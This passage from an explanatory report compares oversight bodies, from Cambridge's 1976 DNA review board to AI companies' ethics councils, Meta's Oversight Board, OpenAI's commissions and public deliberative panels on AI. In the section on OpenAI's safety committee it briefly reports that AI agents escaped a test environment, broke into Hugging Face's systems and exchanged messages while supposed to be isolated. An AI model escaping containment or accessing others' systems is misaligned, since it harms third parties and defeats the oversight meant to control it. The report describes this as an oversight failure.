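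Harvard's later behaviour suggests that it did not regard local oversight as a formality. The university pressed for federal control of the standards, largely because of friction with Cambridge. Congress considered more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978 and passed none. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978), a review of a book by John Lear, reports that scientists used questionable methods to stop what they called "housewives" from interfering. They probably would not have done so if they had been sure of getting their way. Still, Harvard may have resented the seven-month delay and the public criticism more than the board's conditions, most of which cost little to meet.

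Sullivan's instructions limited the board more than any lobbying did. At the first hearing, Vellucci had asked the scientists whether they had the wisdom "to decide which direction the future of mankind should take", but Sullivan asked the board only about public health in Cambridge. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, published in 1977, raised some of the questions he left out, including whether engineered crops would feed the hungry, given that the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution had not, whether new drugs would distract from the social causes of disease, and how ordinary people could gain control of science policy. Sullivan's instructions also left out financial interests, which soon became important because several of the scientists who argued against regulation stood to profit from the technique.

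These were serious questions, but nine residents could not have settled them in four months, and a city council had little power over world agriculture or federal research budgets. If Sullivan had included these questions, the board would probably have split or produced a document too general to become law. The narrow question gave the board its influence, but it also limited the dispute to laboratory safety, and people who objected to the research for other reasons never got a comparable hearing.

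### The committee that stayed

The ordinance established a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review all proposals for recombinant DNA research, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations. Its members were the health commissioner or a deputy, the chair of the Health Policy Board or a substitute, and at least three others appointed by the city manager. The ordinance did not require a lay body. In December 1977, three former members of the review board advised the committee. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that they urged a broad review.

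In October 1980 the committee heard three hours of argument over a plan by Biogen, a private company, for a research and manufacturing plant in East Cambridge. Residents warned of "biological pollution" (*City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans*, The Harvard Crimson, 1980). Walter Gilbert, a Harvard professor who had just won the Nobel Prize and had helped found Biogen, assured the committee that the plant would be safe. The city then set stricter rules for companies than it had originally set for universities.

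Neighbouring towns were copying Cambridge by then. In January 1981 about 200 people attended a hearing in Somerville, where another company wanted to build. The mayor and an alderman proposed an ordinance modelled on Cambridge's, with an added ban on P3 work, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed laws on DNA research.

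Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1983. Vellucci said at the opening ceremony that he had no worries about recombinant DNA research as long as the company paid its taxes. Clem, the councillor who had caught Ptashne in a contradiction, became a property developer and helped turn the surrounding district, Kendall Square, into a centre of the biotechnology industry.

The committee still exists, as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and 130 companies hold its permits. Its chairman, Sam Lipson, who is also the city's director of environmental health, says that clear local rules helped attract Biogen. A company might well prefer a city that had already debated the research and set conditions for it. But Kendall Square also had empty land and two research universities nearby, and Lipson is assessing a system he runs. The industry's growth shows that permanent local oversight was compatible with a great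 deal of research, which many Harvard scientists had doubted in 1976.

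## Advisory councils appointed by technology and AI companies

Technology and AI companies have usually appointed their own outside advisers, unlike the review board in Cambridge, which answered to a city that could stop the research. Nearly all of these company-appointed bodies are expert councils made up of professors, doctors, lawyers, executives and former officials. Their record is still relevant to lay boards because it shows what these companies tell outsiders and what they do with advice. A company that gives little attention to well-known specialists will probably not give more to a panel of residents.

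### What a company has to settle

A company that sets up an ethics board or council has five main choices to make: what the body is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it reaches decisions and what resources it gets.

A council's responsibilities may be as loose as advising senior managers on strategy. It can also interpret the company's published principles, watch for extreme risks or help select its directors. Some councils review AI models before release, which is useful because the company can still hold a dangerous model back. But members can judge a release only if they understand the system and have time to study it.

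An internal body is made up of employees, who can find things out easily because they know whom to ask. Microsoft has had one, known as Aether. Google DeepMind has had two, one that reviews projects against the company's AI principles and another for extreme risks from future systems. However, managers can dismiss an internal body's members or close it. An external body is harder to silence but sees mainly what the company shows it. A contract can oblige the company to follow the external body's decisions, but if the company broke the contract, it might only have to pay compensation. Voting rights attached to a special class of shares are harder for the company to ignore.

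Existing bodies have had between 5 and 22 members, who each give anywhere from an hour or two a week to half a working week. Seemingly minor rules can matter a great deal. A body that requires a very large majority to act will tend to do nothing, as the Hanford board did over grouting, and members who can meet only when the company calls them cannot respond to an emergency. Budgets range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Money paid into a trust years in advance gives the company less leverage than a grant it renews every year.

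### Google's council of 2019

Google chose its advisers quickly and had to drop them within days. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), by Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, announced a group of eight on 26 March. The members included an economist who studied privacy, a mathematician, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. The principles dated from 2018, when, Time reported, an employee rebellion forced the company to retreat from a military contract.

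The council's membership was controversial. Many employees objected to the views of one member, Kay Coles James, who was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member ran a drone company, which was awkward given the earlier dispute over military work. Four days after the announcement, the privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, said he had declined his invitation. Google staff started a petition against James the next day, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019) reported thousands of signatures from employees and others, while Time counted hundreds of employees.

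Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and apparently before it had met. The council gave no advice, so it is unknown whether Google would have followed any. The episode shows that staff could change the company's plans in a week, which few advisory bodies have done.

Better preparation might have helped. At Fernald, the Department of Energy had hired an outsider to choose the members and draft the charter, whereas Google presented its staff and the public with a finished list. But an outsider would also have struggled to provide the "diverse perspectives" Google wanted without upsetting its staff, because a council with a range of political opinion will include people whom some employees find unacceptable. The federal balance rule did not bind Google, and its employees strongly influenced which viewpoints the council could include.

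### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had an AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board that lasted about three years. The board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and covered travel costs. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, ran the meetings, did research and drafted the reports. The San Onofre panel had no such outside professional help.

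In June 2022 Axon announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. It had not consulted its AI ethics board about the school plan. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned publicly, which effectively ended the board, and Axon paused the project within days.

The resignations probably contributed to the pause, although the idea of armed drones in schools would have drawn heavy criticism anyway. Resignation is the one sanction every advisory body has, and this board used it when it would embarrass the company most. But it works only once, and it leaves the company without its most determined critics. It also depends on the members' standing, because nine unknown residents who quit an ethics board might not make national news as nine experts do.

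### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta gave its outside reviewers far more security and some real power. It launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years of funding at a time into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. Meta appoints the trustees, so the separation is incomplete, but it cannot easily respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next year's budget. Members work part-time for a reported six-figure salary and serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A committee of current members proposes new members.

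The Board rules on whether individual posts should stay up, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond to them publicly. Few of the boards at hazardous sites had such a clear right to a response.

The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two of its members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Department of Energy's figure for its local boards was 84 per cent, also in whole or in part. Neither figure measures influence, and comparing them means little because the two organisations may define "in part" differently and the Oversight Board may ask for more.

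The binding rulings are much better evidence because Meta has already decided what to do with a post before the Board takes up the case. When the Board overrules Meta, the original decision shows what would have happened without the Board. No other body described so far offers such a clear comparison. But each ruling applies to only one post, and critics have accused the Board of avoiding controversial cases and measuring its success badly.

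Yoshino and Lemos think that AI companies should copy the structure. They want outside bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons, and that judge the company by standards it cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law. At a minimum, they write, such a body needs:

- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause;
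- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public answer from the company to both.

Yoshino and Lemos are recommending their own institution, which they concede is "far from perfect". Their list still addresses much of what went wrong at Hanford and on the chemical industry's national panel, but it does not include lay membership. They use "representative" to mean drawn from different regions and cultures. Yoshino is a professor of constitutional law, and Lemos is a technology lawyer.

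### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit business, which the nonprofit controlled. By early 2025 OpenAI was trying to release the business from that control to raise more money. It needed approval from California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. A group of nonprofits and unions had just asked him to stop the plan.

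On 15 April OpenAI (2025) named a commission to advise on its philanthropy and gave it 90 days to report. The members were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher; Robert Ross, a doctor who had run a large health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and former campaign leader. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, convened it. None specialized in AI, but OpenAI chose them for their standing, so the commission was a temporary expert council, not a lay board.

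Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, suspected that the commission was partly meant to win support for the restructuring. Her suspicion was reasonable given the timing, but the commissioners took steps to protect their independence. Newsday reported that they decided early on to have no contact with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though they did talk to the company's senior engineers. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) described its access to the most senior researchers as "unfettered" and wrote that it had initiated every engagement itself. Over three months it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, through meetings in California communities and written submissions.

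OpenAI made the biggest decision before its board could receive the commission's report. On 5 May, 20 days after naming the commissioners, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh its mission alongside its shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) called this a reversal. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) defended the new plan in a letter to the attorney general. The commission's report is dated 16 July, ten weeks after the announcement.

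The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the restructuring in law, which makes them a much likelier cause of the decision than private influence from the commissioners. OpenAI said it had listened to both attorneys general and to "civic leaders", a term that might include the commissioners. But in his letter to staff that day, Altman mentioned the "newly appointed" commissioners only as people OpenAI would work with on the details, and said that he looked forward to their ideas on philanthropy.

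OpenAI had never asked the commission who should control the company, but the commissioners addressed the question and called AI "too consequential" for the private sector to govern alone. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, so readers can compare the commissioners' main proposals with the outcome.

| What the commission recommended in July | What OpenAI had done by the end of October |
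|---|---|
| A nonprofit board whose highest loyalty is to the mission | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, but all except one of its own directors also sat on the company's board |
| Secure funding for the nonprofit | The Foundation received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion |
| Continued oversight by the attorneys general | OpenAI made 20 concessions to them |
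| An emergency fund for community organisations | A $50 million "People-First AI Fund" |
| Investment in economic opportunity, AI literacy and community groups | An initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical protection against AI risks |
| A public record of how people's views changed decisions | A brief statement of thanks for the report |

Most of the apparently high uptake in the first three rows is agreement with what OpenAI had already announced or was negotiating with officials. The May plan had given the nonprofit both control and a large shareholding. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI board chair Bret Taylor (2025) credited the talks with the attorneys general for several changes. He also wrote that the $25 billion commitment "builds on" the commission's recommendations.

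That claim is hard to accept for most of the money. OpenAI had named health and science as likely causes when it appointed the commissioners in April. The commission did mention health and ask for independent safety research, but its own priorities were closing economic gaps, teaching people to understand AI and giving communities more say over grants. It most likely influenced the $50 million fund, which is one five-hundredth the size of the later commitment. The fund's purpose is closer to the commission's priorities, and its name echoes the title of the commission's report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*.

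In its reply to the report, OpenAI thanked the commissioners and promised to keep listening, but it neither accepted nor rejected any of their recommendations. The commission had asked for a process in which people could trace how their advice had changed things "or why it did not". It had also passed on a complaint from organisers, teachers, parents and others that consultation too often comes after decisions have been made. The commission itself was consulted after the decision about who would control OpenAI.

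### The well-being council

OpenAI's next council had a narrower subject and specialist members. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on 14 October, introduced a group to advise on how ChatGPT and the video app Sora affect people's emotions and mental health. The members study subjects such as young people's use of social media, child development and digital treatment for depression. Ross, the doctor from the nonprofit commission, also joined this council. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and meetings, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

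The announcement gives one example of expert advice having an effect. When OpenAI was developing parental controls, it asked individual experts which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. This is plausible, and a badly worded alert could harm a family. But the advice came before the council formally existed, it concerned how to carry out a decision OpenAI had already made, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI. To judge the council's influence, an outsider would need to know what it had advised against and whether OpenAI went ahead anyway. OpenAI did not promise to publish the council's advice or to respond to it publicly.

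### Two bodies with formal powers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are sometimes mentioned alongside these councils, but both have powers beyond giving advice, and neither is made up of laypeople.

The trust holds a special class of Anthropic's shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors it can elect has grown over time, and Yoshino and Lemos report that its appointees now form a majority of the board. Caputo (2024) writes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic selected the first trustees for their understanding of AI's risks, benefits and effects on society. The trustees influence the company indirectly, by choosing directors, and do not rule on its products.

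Yoshino and Lemos admire the design but object that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override the trust. A one-year term could make a trustee cautious, depending on who decides whether to renew it.

OpenAI's committee is part of the company's governing structure. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). An independent oversight committee followed later that year, according to Caputo. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety and security across all of the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release.

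The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticizes the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened. Even so, two postponed releases are stronger evidence of influence than anything known about OpenAI's advisory councils.

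The committee's formal power did not guarantee that it was informed about safety problems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Employees had noticed in May that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures. It also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. Caputo had warned in 2024 that OpenAI's directors relied for safety information on groups whose members the chief executive appointed.

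Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY in July. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was on OpenAI's safety committee in August, according to Inside Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

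Christiano's appointment may also affect how independent the Foundation is. By late October 2026, OpenAI must have a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's statement mentions only the Foundation's board, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is also joining the company's board, in which case he would not meet the requirement.

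### No standing lay board

No frontier AI developer appears to have a standing lay advisory board. The outside bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta consist of experts, executives and public figures, and the known committees at Google DeepMind and Microsoft are internal. AI companies have consulted ordinary people through temporary panels. A company could have an unannounced lay board, but it would have little reason to keep the board secret if its purpose were to show that the company listens to the public.

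OpenAI's commission came close to proposing a lay public advisory board. It recommended that the nonprofit set up advisory structures that "reflect the people the nonprofit claims to serve" and give those people some way to register dissent. It also suggested an independent report card a year later, which would cover whether community governance existed "as a structure with consequence". Taylor's account of the restructuring, published three months after the commission's report, does not mention any such body.

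## Panels of ordinary people asked about AI

AI companies have mostly consulted the public through one-off exercises. By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024). Deliberative democracy is based on the idea that people's opinions are a better guide to decisions after they have studied a question and discussed it with others. Some of the companies' exercises involved very little discussion. A county in Washington state held a much fuller deliberation in 2026.

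### Selection by lot

Organisers of public panels often choose members by lot in two stages. They post invitations to thousands of randomly selected people, then draw lots among those who reply to form a group that matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and place of residence. The lottery prevents a sponsor from filling the panel with people it expects to agree with it.

Experts first brief the members on the question. The members then discuss it, vote on recommendations and hand over a report. If the sponsor has another question later, the organisers draw new members. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the nonprofit Civic Genius, calls the process "fun jury duty" in HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026).

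Serving on a panel is voluntary, unlike jury duty, so random selection does less to make the panel representative. People who distrust the sponsor or work at weekends are more likely to ignore the invitation, and matching the panel to the population by age and sex does not fully correct for their absence. A small panel can also miss minority opinions by chance. If 5 per cent of the population holds a view, the probability that nobody in a random group of 29 holds it is 0.95²⁹, or about 23 per cent. A random sample of 500 almost certainly includes people who hold it, but 500 people can't hold one conversation, so large panels split into small groups.

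### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered about 1,000 people to draft a public version, according to *Let the Public Govern AI* in Tech Policy Press. Participants voted online on short statements about how an AI model should behave, and could add their own. Researchers then turned the statements with broad support into principles. The participants did not meet, so the exercise was closer to a survey than a panel.

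In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues compared an experimental model they had trained on the public's constitution with one trained on principles from Anthropic. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. A developer could therefore use principles from the public without making its model noticeably worse, at least on those tests.

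The effect on the models that Anthropic sells was much smaller. The most likely trace is a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which *Decoding Alignment* (2025) says was added to the constitution for Claude 3. As late as June 2026, Frazier wrote in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight had shaped Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its model rules

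In 2023, OpenAI offered grants for experiments in public input. It described them as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it said early results had informed some changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

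OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more developed version of this kind of panel. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI did not ask them to read its Model Spec. Researchers picked prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good response.

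An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for places where its ranking differed from the participants'. Another AI model proposed some changes to the Spec and tested whether the new wording would bring the two rankings closer together. A researcher proposed others after reading the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

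Participants agreed with the AI ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the 80 per cent is weak evidence that the public supports the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec. The average also hides disagreements among participants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a different set of human feedback, concludes that the search for a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus".

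OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's findings, gives one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not:

- **Adopted.** The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group for manipulation. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, whatever the topic, politician or party.
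- **Not adopted.** Many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale.
- **Deferred.** A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards.

OpenAI had good reason to refuse the tailored political content. Its participants had judged single answers and had not considered what would happen if a campaign sent a million different messages to a million voters. But OpenAI had designed the exercise that way, and so had created its own reason to set the participants' view aside. A panel that met for several days could have heard about the risk and then said whether it still wanted the change.

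The survey supported allowing erotica, which OpenAI already planned to do, so a later decision to allow it would be weak evidence of the public's influence. The company also did not check with participants that its final proposals reflected what they had meant. It deserves credit for releasing the data and admitting most of these weaknesses.

### Meta's forums and the industry-wide forum

Meta's exercises come closer to real panels. They use Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced information, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Meta ran a forum on bullying and harassment in 2022 before turning to AI. The table draws on Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Meta's *Community Forums* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

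| Date | Participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How should AI agents personalise what they do and interact with users? |
| November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | How should people use AI agents, and where are agents most valuable? |

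In the 2025 forum, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Nonprofits and academics checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by making a purchase. Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more willing to accept those uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a user's location or language.

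The participants' answers are usable, but neither Stanford nor Meta names a product that changed because of them or a proposal that a company turned down. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". She was describing agreement with what Cohere was already doing, and a company could adopt many recommendations of that kind without being influenced by them.

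Kris Rose, who helped build the programme at Meta, told Democracy Technologies after the 2023 forum that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real". But by 2026 he had left Meta, and in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) he writes that many early projects on AI, which he does not name, were seen as "nice to have" and easily kept apart from core governance. He still supports the method. Stanford has planned another industry-wide forum for 2026 with more companies.

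### The Snohomish County assembly

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents how its government should use AI. Sanford's *Cascade PBS reporting prompts "Civic Assembly" in Snohomish County* (2026) traces the idea partly to articles by the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX. The articles revealed that city employees in Washington state used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. In July 2025 the county council voted 3 to 1 to hold an assembly, which a Republican and a Democrat on the council backed together.

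KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) covered the assembly over three weekends that spring. The organisers had planned for about 40 members, and 29 took part, including a social worker, a retired engineer and a software engineer who used AI every day. The organisers paid each member $500 and provided childcare. Each member worked for around 40 hours, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, which makes the pay about $12.50 an hour.

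Professors, lawyers and AI company leaders briefed the members. The members also received a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI.

The county executive kept staff from explaining the tools to the assembly in order to protect its independence, although one of the sponsoring councilmembers had recommended sending people from the IT department. Members therefore wrote rules for staff they could not question. The Cambridge review board of 1976 could call on city staff and still reach its own conclusions, so the assembly probably missed out on more information than protecting its independence required.

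A recommendation needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. Members wanted staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer a resident's email, and wanted people to make all final decisions. They also asked for legal recourse for residents whose data leaks. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79 per cent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

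The high threshold stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also lets six people block a recommendation. The assembly reduced this problem by listing proposals with 50 to 80 per cent support separately in its report.

Councilmembers said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law. Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reports that the council had recognised the assembly's work by mid-July. This recognition does not commit the county to any action, and it is unclear whether the county has since acted on any of the 35 recommendations. The county had no deadline like the Cambridge moratorium and could keep using its AI tools while it considered them.

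Other public bodies have included AI in broader consultations. The European Commission brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries to discuss democratic resilience, with AI as one of many topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations over three months. The Commission promised that these would "inform its work", which does not require it to adopt any of them.

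### Do participants learn and change their views?

Some members of the Snohomish assembly changed their minds, in different directions. Dhruv Raithatha, the software engineer, arrived keen on efficiency and came to give more weight to social effects and fairness. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether. By the end she thought it could help with services such as translation, and she understood that stopping everything was "completely not an option". She may have been persuaded on that point or simply have accepted the limits of what the county had asked.

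These accounts come from two people who spoke to a reporter. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, as the evaluator. FIDE also advised on the assembly's design, so it will partly be assessing its own work.

Deliberative Polling produces better evidence because the same people answer the same questions before and after deliberating. Researchers also need a similar group that answers both questionnaires without taking part, to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of answering twice or reading the news. Even then, a change of opinion may reflect the influence of a confident participant or a one-sided briefing rather than learning, so it matters who writes the materials. Testing factual knowledge before and after would help to distinguish learning from such influence.

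The answers about medical and financial agents are better evidence that deliberation adds useful information. Participants named safeguards that would make them more willing to accept such agents, which helps a designer more than a yes or no.

### What the companies did not ask

The published questions in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta exercises concern how a model should behave and what its users should control. None covers whether a company should build or release a model, what level of danger should stop a release, or whether development should pause. Panels elsewhere may have discussed these subjects.

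Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, made a similar criticism in a speech reported in demnext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. She said that the companies set the agenda, often leave out key questions, and are not bound by the answers, but she still called the exercises "important building blocks". Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* supports her point about the agenda, since it describes the topics as questions "the AI industry is considering". OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change higher-priority rules in its Model Spec.

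The Snohomish assembly came closer to setting a safety threshold than the companies did. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system whose audited error rate exceeded 15 per cent, while others preferred 5 per cent. Neither number means much until someone defines an error, because misspelling a name is far less serious than misdirecting an ambulance. But the members understood that they were choosing how much risk to accept, and people with no technical background can reasonably make that choice once specialists have explained what the numbers measure.

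Public bodies restrict the agenda too. Jessica Rhodes, a member worried about data centres, said the facilitators kept steering the group away from environmental concerns. Youngblood replied that they had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add them to the report as an appendix. People who fill in a company's online survey cannot add a question in a similar way.

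### Panels compared with standing boards

A public panel chosen by lottery can represent a population much better than most of the boards at hazardous sites did, because a lottery reaches people with no connection to the sponsor. Those boards attracted people with a stake in the site. The panel's short term also protects against capture, because members leave before they can become friendly with the managers or depend on them for information and status. A sponsor also has little to gain from delaying appointments that last only three weekends.

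The sponsor can still steer a panel by choosing its question, briefing materials and speakers. Members who meet for a few days are less likely to notice this than people who have watched the same company for a decade.

A panel's greatest weakness is that its members do not stay on to follow up. The Alaska council could keep pressing the state about the oil terminal's liners for years, but none of OpenAI's 1,000 participants has a continuing role in which to ask what happened to the changes the company deferred. Employees with safety concerns also cannot take them to a panel that has disbanded, whereas workers in Valdez took theirs to the council.

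The Snohomish members saw this problem themselves. They recommended a permanent oversight board of technical experts, community members and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them. Mhindra Lukka, a member, expected new issues to arise that the assembly had not had time to consider.

Frazier proposes a council of a hundred Americans, chosen by lot, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public, and the federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three. The lottery would keep companies from choosing the members, and the contracts would give companies a reason to comply. But government and industry experts would compile the training materials, and a federal agency would vet the submissions, so the members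 would depend on them for much of what they knew. The council would choose only the values that models follow, leaving decisions about release to the companies.

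## What separates the boards that changed decisions from those that did not

Unlike a temporary panel, a standing board has years to follow up its advice, but few of the boards at hazardous sites clearly changed a major decision. The table compares seven of these site boards with the Cambridge review board of 1976. The last column gives each board's best-supported effect, and some of these effects are small.

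| Board | Who appoints | Who pays | Access to documents and site | Expertise | Duty to respond | Who can remake it | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernald | Energy Department, on an outsider's advice | Department, about $250,000 a year | Department's data, including its corrections | Own consultant | Department policy | Department | Neighbours accepted on-site disposal |
| Rocky Flats | Department approves | Department, $500,000 for one study | Department at first explained its assumptions poorly | Firm the board chose | Department policy | Department | An independent study, and probably a lower soil limit |
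| Hanford before October 2026 | Groups nominate, department approves | Department, as part of a $2.9 million programme | Lacked important tank-waste documents in the 1990s | Members and agency briefings | Three agencies answer consensus advice | Department | Public questioning of officials |
| Alaska council | 19 member organisations | Alyeska, $4.27 million in 2025 | Same site access as officials, by contract | Staff, volunteers and contractors | Only "serious" consideration | Its members; the Coast Guard certifies it yearly | Safety corrections after its 2023 assessment |
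| Shell, Martinez | Two local officials chose five members, who chose the rest | Shell, sum unreported | What Shell disclosed | Shell's offer to fund an expert | None reported | Shell | Shell removed asphalt |
| Elmira | Township | Unreported | Dialogue required by Responsible Care | Firm hired to review the company's work | None reported | Township | First committee helped direct the clean-up, by the company's account |
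| San Onofre | Owners choose most | Owners, no set budget | Updates and tours | Owners' staff and invited speakers | None | Owners | Study of canister monitoring |
| Cambridge | City manager | City, sum unreported | Could request laboratory plans and safety reports | Medical members and opposing scientists | None, but the moratorium set a deadline | City | Extra safeguards became law |

These boards differ in too many ways for the table to show why some did better. The Alaska council has the most money, for example, but it also began after the Exxon Valdez spill. Comparisons within a single case are more useful, because the site, the industry and the local people stay roughly the same while something about the board changes.

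### Four comparisons within a single case

Rocky Flats is the best of these comparisons. Before the outside study, the board could only object to the agencies' soil level and state its own long-term goal. Afterwards it could propose a calculated limit, and in 2003 the agencies adopted a level for surface soil that was about 98 per cent of the way from their old figure to the outside firm's.

The board, the site and the three agencies stayed the same, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of adding a credible alternative number to a complaint. But seven years passed between the two agreements, and the regulators may have had their own reasons to want a lower level. The study brought money and expertise at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

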